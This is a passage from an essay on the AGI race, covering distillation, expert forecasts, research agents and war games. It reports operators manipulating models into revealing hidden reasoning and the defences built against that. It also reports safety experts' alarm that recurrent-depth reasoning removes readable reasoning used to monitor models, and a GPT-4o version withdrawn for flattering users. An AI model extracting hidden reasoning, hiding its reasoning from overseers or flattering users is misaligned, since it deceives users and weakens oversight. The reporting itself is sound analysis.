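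The acceleration could also depend partly on the choice of tests. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably includes more internal tests, the model represented six months of progress in two months.

### Learning from a rival's answers

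Distillation means using one model's answers to train another. A developer can send a rival's strong model thousands or millions of questions and train its own model to produce similar replies, without knowing how the rival built the original. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists distillation, industrial espionage and obtaining more chips as three ways for Chinese companies to close the gap.

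Distillation is also routine. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells distillation as a service. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open models, and Elon Musk's xAI has distilled from OpenAI. The dispute is about distilling a closed model to build a competitor, which the leading American companies' terms forbid.

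Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee about the most detailed accusation, Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like an ordinary busy customer's.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) in this way, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. It tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of performance with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. On a difficult mathematics exam, R1 scored 80%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings still has to do its own large-scale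 reinforcement learning.

Distillation could explain why followers' abilities are uneven. In July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have collected mostly answers about general knowledge and programming, which would explain the model's weaker cyber-security results. However, Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so the public version could have influenced only the last part of Kimi K3's training.

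### Countermeasures in 2026

A model's written reasoning is especially useful to anyone trying to copy the model because it shows how to reach an answer. OpenAI has hidden most of this reasoning since o1, but people have found ways to extract it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing the hidden reasoning, without breaking into any database.

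OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed in November with automatic filters, investigations of suspicious accounts and changes to training. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises some of these measures. A filter checks whether a model is putting its reasoning into the instructions it sends to other software. If a user edits an earlier message, the system deletes the hidden reasoning that followed it, so that the user cannot get the model to reveal it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

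Anthropic reported similar progress in October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), writing that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%. The exact figure matters. If a distiller had been collecting 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would still leave 10 billion, more than twice the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1, while a 99% cut would leave only 1 billion.

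Another defence lets people see a model's reasoning but makes it poor training material for other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) reports experiments that changed how a model chose its words. The model solved mathematics problems as well as before, but models trained on its reasoning did much worse.

These defences disadvantage honest customers. O'Shei argues that people who rely on an AI agent need to see its reasoning to notice when the agent goes wrong. The defences also cannot recover answers that rivals have already collected, or stop rivals from distilling open models.

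### Reasoning that never becomes text

In September 2026, journalists reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary language model runs through its layers once for each token it writes. A model with recurrent depth runs through some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

The basic idea was not secret, since academic researchers had published a small model of this kind in February 2025, but OpenAI has not shared how to make it work in a leading model. The press reports gave rivals only weak evidence that this can be done, because nobody outside the company can tell how much of Astra's ability comes from the technique. The technique should also make distillation harder, since reasoning that a model never writes down cannot leak as text.

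Safety researchers also object to the technique because written reasoning is one of the main ways to check what a model is doing. In Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls the reports extremely concerning, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz fears a race to the bottom among AI companies. Astra reportedly makes only limited use of the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving readable reasoning remained a core goal. The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* suggests that other companies are also changing how their models reason.

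### What holds followers back

A follower that learns a method on the day of a rival's release must still train a model, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. R1 came 4.3 months after o1-preview, so DeepSeek would have had little time to discover the method in between, which is another sign that it had started earlier.

Compute is the main limit on how quickly developers catch up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Companies use most of their research compute for experiments rather than the final training run, so a published method saves followers some of the cost. But Z.ai and MiniMax still spend more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that they cannot rely on copying alone. According to Epoch AI, the leaders can copy too, especially from open models, so shared ideas do not necessarily narrow the gap.

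A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match one of the leader's old models once better methods have cut the compute needed for that performance tenfold. The faster methods improve, the sooner this happens.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives the highest rate. Readers who discussed it thought that threefold a year was too low but 60-fold was probably too high, partly because newer models are better tuned to the tests. The lags in 2026 were mostly four to ten months, which fits the faster rates. The same calculation shows how a follower can stay a few months behind indefinitely without overtaking, since the leader also uses the improved methods.

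Money alone does not remove this limit. According to CAISI, Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, even though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. But American export controls restrict which chips a Chinese company can buy, however much it raises. Some companies get around the controls by renting computers abroad or smuggling chips, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia hardware.

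The leaders also have an advantage in staff and data, though a less decisive one. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. People who change jobs carry methods both to and from the leaders. The large closed developers also have more business customers, whose use of the models shows where the models fail on real work. That may be one reason followers' models do better on benchmarks than in practice.

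### Who has entered and who has left

The number of serious developers has grown since scaling became a known way to improve models. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023, three years after GPT-3. CAISI described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, as a sign that more Chinese companies were joining the leading developers in China and of open models worldwide. A few newer companies are pursuing approaches other than larger language models.

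Several companies have left the race. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had raised more than $1 billion, and Amazon did much the same with Adept. In China, 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025 and began building products on DeepSeek's models instead. These exits fit the claim that when the route to a technology is known, laggards that cannot afford to keep up drop out. 01.AI also had a better alternative to continuing, because it could use a rival's model for free.

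Developers that fell behind have sometimes caught up again. Meta's Llama models were once the leading open models, but Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people were discussing all came from China. After the disappointing Llama 4, Meta set up a new laboratory, a second attempt that few other developers could have afforded. By September 2026, it was again among the companies whose models were ahead of Kimi K3.

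Followers can also earn money without catching up. A technology executive at Mozilla told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. In the patent models, a firm that expected to finish second had little reason to continue, but an AI developer six months behind can still have a large business.

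## What experts and war games say about the route to AGI

The lags of 2025 and 2026 show how quickly AI developers matched abilities that a rival had demonstrated. The race to AGI is a speed contest only if the methods behind those abilities can also produce AGI, and experts disagree about whether they can.

### Is scaling enough?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, divides the dispute into two questions: whether more computing power will keep making models better, and whether those improvements lead to general intelligence. Models could improve steadily on every test and still lack something that AGI requires.

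In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that reinforcement learning can take AI well beyond human ability in any field with a source of feedback, as it did in the board game Go, and that developers have only begun to scale it up. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The condition about feedback matters a great deal, because a program can check a proof within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good.

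*From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects that developers can scale up models and their computing power by a few more factors of ten, although parts of the approach seem to be nearing their limits. It leaves open whether this would be enough for superintelligence. It is more concerned about whether the economy can supply the necessary money and resources for long enough. If that is the main obstacle, developers already know the route, and the race favours those that can keep funding it.

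Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the case for new ideas in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies could spend money on a known recipe with little risk, and thought the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. They need far more examples to learn a skill, and they can do very well in tests but make basic mistakes in ordinary work. He doubted that making models a hundred times larger would transform them.

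Other critics went further at a major AI conference in late 2025, where researchers argued that language models still could not reason or understand cause and effect, according to TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025). The claim about reasoning is hard to defend after the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026. The most recent expert panel makes a narrower argument. Its 12 members, convened by Stanford, concluded in November that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). They expect the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Developers already know how to give a model more time, so only part of this forecast depends on undiscovered methods.

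Some laboratory leaders avoid choosing between the two views. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a collection of their remarks, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling and the rest into new ideas. It also notes that reasoning models and the use of software tools both came after GPT-4, when some researchers already felt that something was missing. The methods of 2023 were not sufficient, but progress continued.

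This history suggests that both views could be partly right. AGI may require several more ideas. But if a leading company finds one every year or so and its rivals match it within months, the race will feel like a speed contest even though nobody knows the whole route. A company that is behind would then have repeated chances to move ahead, as in the patent models with several stages. It would have far fewer chances if the next idea proved hard to copy.

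### What researchers answered

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the most widely quoted survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that about 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the survey's 475 participants, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies.

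The 76% may represent far fewer people than took part in the survey, because participants chose which topics to answer. AAAI (2025) notes, for example, that only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, and warns that this group selected itself. The wording was also loose enough that "unlikely" could have come from someone who thought AGI needed one more advance on the scale of reasoning models or from someone who expected to wait a century. The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as the first reasoning models were appearing, so respondents may not have agreed on what "current approaches" included.

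Both sides also have something to gain from their answers. Academic researchers benefit when new ideas matter, and company leaders' predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computers (Fortune, 2025).

A second source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked about a demanding version of AGI. The system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel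 will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert puts the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%.

We can't tell from these dates what the experts think about the route. One may expect AGI in 2050 because a crucial idea is missing, and another because building enough power stations will take that long. In an earlier white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) traced about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The difference matters for contention because developers who disagree may choose different routes. In the earlier example with three routes, they crowded onto the favourite because they all agreed which one it was, and they would have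 spread out if each had favoured a different one.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Several of the panel's forecasts about abilities have already met the evidence.

| Forecast | When experts made it | Median expert's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | August–September 2025 | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI, November 2026 |
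| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert needs | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems and the model solved five of them. But the errors all underestimated progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts had also underestimated progress on three older tests.

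The question about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million award, is the most useful here because forecasters explained their reasoning. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), most of those who gave high chances thought that gradual improvements to language models would be enough, especially with proof-checking software and human help. Those who gave low chances often argued that language models fundamentally could not do this kind of work and that it required entirely new architectures. Some instead pointed to the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. They thought this ruled out the early dates however good AI became.

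The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore counts against the forecasters who thought language models were a dead end for deep mathematics, unless the companies had by then found new methods that they have not published. It is weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly, because mathematics is the kind of field in which Brundage's argument should hold first.

Brundage's own forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, but the best model was then solving a third of those hard programming problems. The panel underestimated the pace, so there is no reason so far to accept either timetable in full.

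### What investors are betting on

Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that promise a different approach. Safe Superintelligence raised about $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Yann LeCun argued while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that scaling language models would not produce human-level AI. He left to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The company is working on "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves.

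Investors can make such bets without believing that scaling will fail. If success would make a company worth $1 trillion, a $32 billion valuation makes sense to an investor who thinks the company has only about a 3% chance of succeeding, ignoring the delay before any payoff and dilution from later share sales. Investors can also fund both approaches. Most of the money still goes to companies using known methods. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, about ten times as much as those two fundraisings combined.

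The new companies support the claim about contention, because doubt about the route has let people with little revenue raise enough money to enter. How much they can do with it depends on how much their ideas cost to test. A billion dollars pays for many small experiments but few training runs as large as the leaders' largest.

### Can AI search for the missing ideas?

If AI could do research cheaply, developers could try many routes to AGI at once. Progress toward this has been rapid. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

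Gains on single tasks compound over a project. Suppose testing a new idea takes four tasks in a row, each of which succeeds or fails independently of the others. OpenAI's agents would have completed about 0.3% of such tests without help in March and 4.5% in October. That is 16 times as many, but people would still have had to step in on nearly every test.

New companies can also afford the agents. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or roughly $600,000 over a working year. A new company with 20 researchers could match that usage per researcher for about $12 million a year, a little over 1% of what AMI Labs raised.

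Computing power for experiments is harder to save. Suppose a first test of a route costs 10, with 4 going to researchers' time and 6 to computing. If AI did the researchers' work for nothing, the same budget would pay for only 67% more tests. To reduce the computing cost too, AI would have to choose experiments better. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. If AI also made that saving here, each test would cost 2.6, and the original budget would pay for nearly four times as many tests.

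Many researchers had expected judgment to be AI's weak point. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 12 of the paper's coauthors predicted how an agent with the abilities of June 2026 would perform. Seven thought that if it missed the highest standard, the cause would be a lack of creativity and judgment, and only one expected it to be poor execution.

Large numbers of agents may not help much with the hardest step. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues that running more agents in parallel speeds up work on many problems but has sharply diminishing returns on difficult ones, though he notes that there is little experimental evidence. If he is right, agents can test thousands of variations on a known method more easily than they can find a new one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*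 describes a stronger doubt, that today's systems could neither become AGI nor invent the design needed for it.

Cheaper research could increase or reduce the number of serious competitors. A newcomer with rented AI agents can find an idea if its value shows up in a small experiment. But when an idea works only at large scale, the leaders can afford to try several routes at once, which leaves their rivals no neglected route to win on. The leaders also use their strongest models internally before anyone else can buy access to them.

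### Is a slow race or a fast one more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether speed or ambiguity is the greater danger, and much of that disagreement follows from their different timelines. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage assumes about two. A government that expects to spend 20 years guessing about its rivals has a lot to gain from shortening that period, while one that expects AGI in 2027 has more reason to worry about being unprepared.

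Kreps adds that AGI could calm crises. Leaders could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and rivals who shared such forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

The bomber and missile gaps support Kreps's view that states misjudge rivals they cannot see. But her examples, the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, all came after the atomic bomb existed. States were still uncertain about how much of the technology a rival had and what the rival meant to do with it.

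Her conclusion also depends on governments and companies being able to follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and the volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure will make openness less likely. Since 2020, the leading companies have sped up while publishing less about their methods, which suggests that it does. Openness can also be dangerous, because in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states that discover they are level in the race may cut back sharply on safety.

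Brundage offers more direct evidence. Outside experts used to have months to test some new models, but by 2025 they often had a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing it to relax safeguards if competitors did. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Brundage accepts that companies had also become more practised at testing, which would partly explain the change, but argues that practice alone should have left fewer known faults at release.

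This evidence links corner-cutting more to competition than to speed, since two close rivals might both cut corners even in a race lasting decades. Slowing everyone down would therefore help only if it also made them less afraid of losing, so Brundage wants common safety standards and a way to verify them.

Kreps and Brundage both want governments to track the large computing centres that AI development requires. Tracking them is a good guide to who is ahead if scaling is enough to reach AGI. But if AGI depends on a new idea, a state could watch every computing centre and still be surprised. Brundage notes that better algorithms let a developer do more with the same hardware.

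### Preparing to come second

Frelinger and Mueller propose "AGI Rideout", a strategy that does not depend on predicting the route to AGI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to leave rivals little to gain by attacking first. The idea comes from the Cold War, when similar measures helped steady the nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly argues for restraint and resilience instead of threats to attack a rival's AI projects.

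The strategy depends on a country being able to survive coming second. James Fearon, who contributed to the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a first strike, partly because nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions. If so, even a state with a large lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

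Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic reason. The winner of a race to AGI would collect the benefits over many years but would also bear the cost of accidents. Suppose AGI brings each country 100 a year, but accidents cost the leader 40 a year and a more careful follower 20. A follower that starts two years late would match the leader's total net gains eight years after the leader started. However, the leader could also learn to be careful, and the example assumes that it does not use its two-year head start to pull further ahead.

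If leaders believed these arguments, they would have less reason to race hard, because being first would seem less valuable. Convincing them may be difficult. Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, which may differ from what it can do.

### War games about a sudden deadline

War games let researchers watch people form such beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the US president in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI and wanted government support.

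The participants' advice depended on how large an advantage they thought the first state to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a large one wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The advice also depended on how soon participants expected AGI, which varied with how they defined it.

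When participants discussed what was holding American companies back, they often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to classified data. These measures make sense if the route to AGI is known. If the companies lacked a crucial idea, more electricity would only help them run more experiments. A Chinese deadline of 12 months encourages the assumption that the route is known, because nobody can sensibly schedule a discovery. Participants did recognise, however, that they needed to judge whether the technical claims were true.

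The exercise recorded what participants believed, but all six groups faced the same scenario, so we cannot tell whether fear of a Chinese lead made people favour acceleration or whether people who already favoured acceleration were more likely to see a Chinese lead as decisive. Everyone also advised the American side, so the exercise did not explore how Chinese leaders would have interpreted the American response. A more informative version would tell half the groups, chosen at random, that China had a working method and needed only to build it, and tell the others that China was funding a search that might fail.
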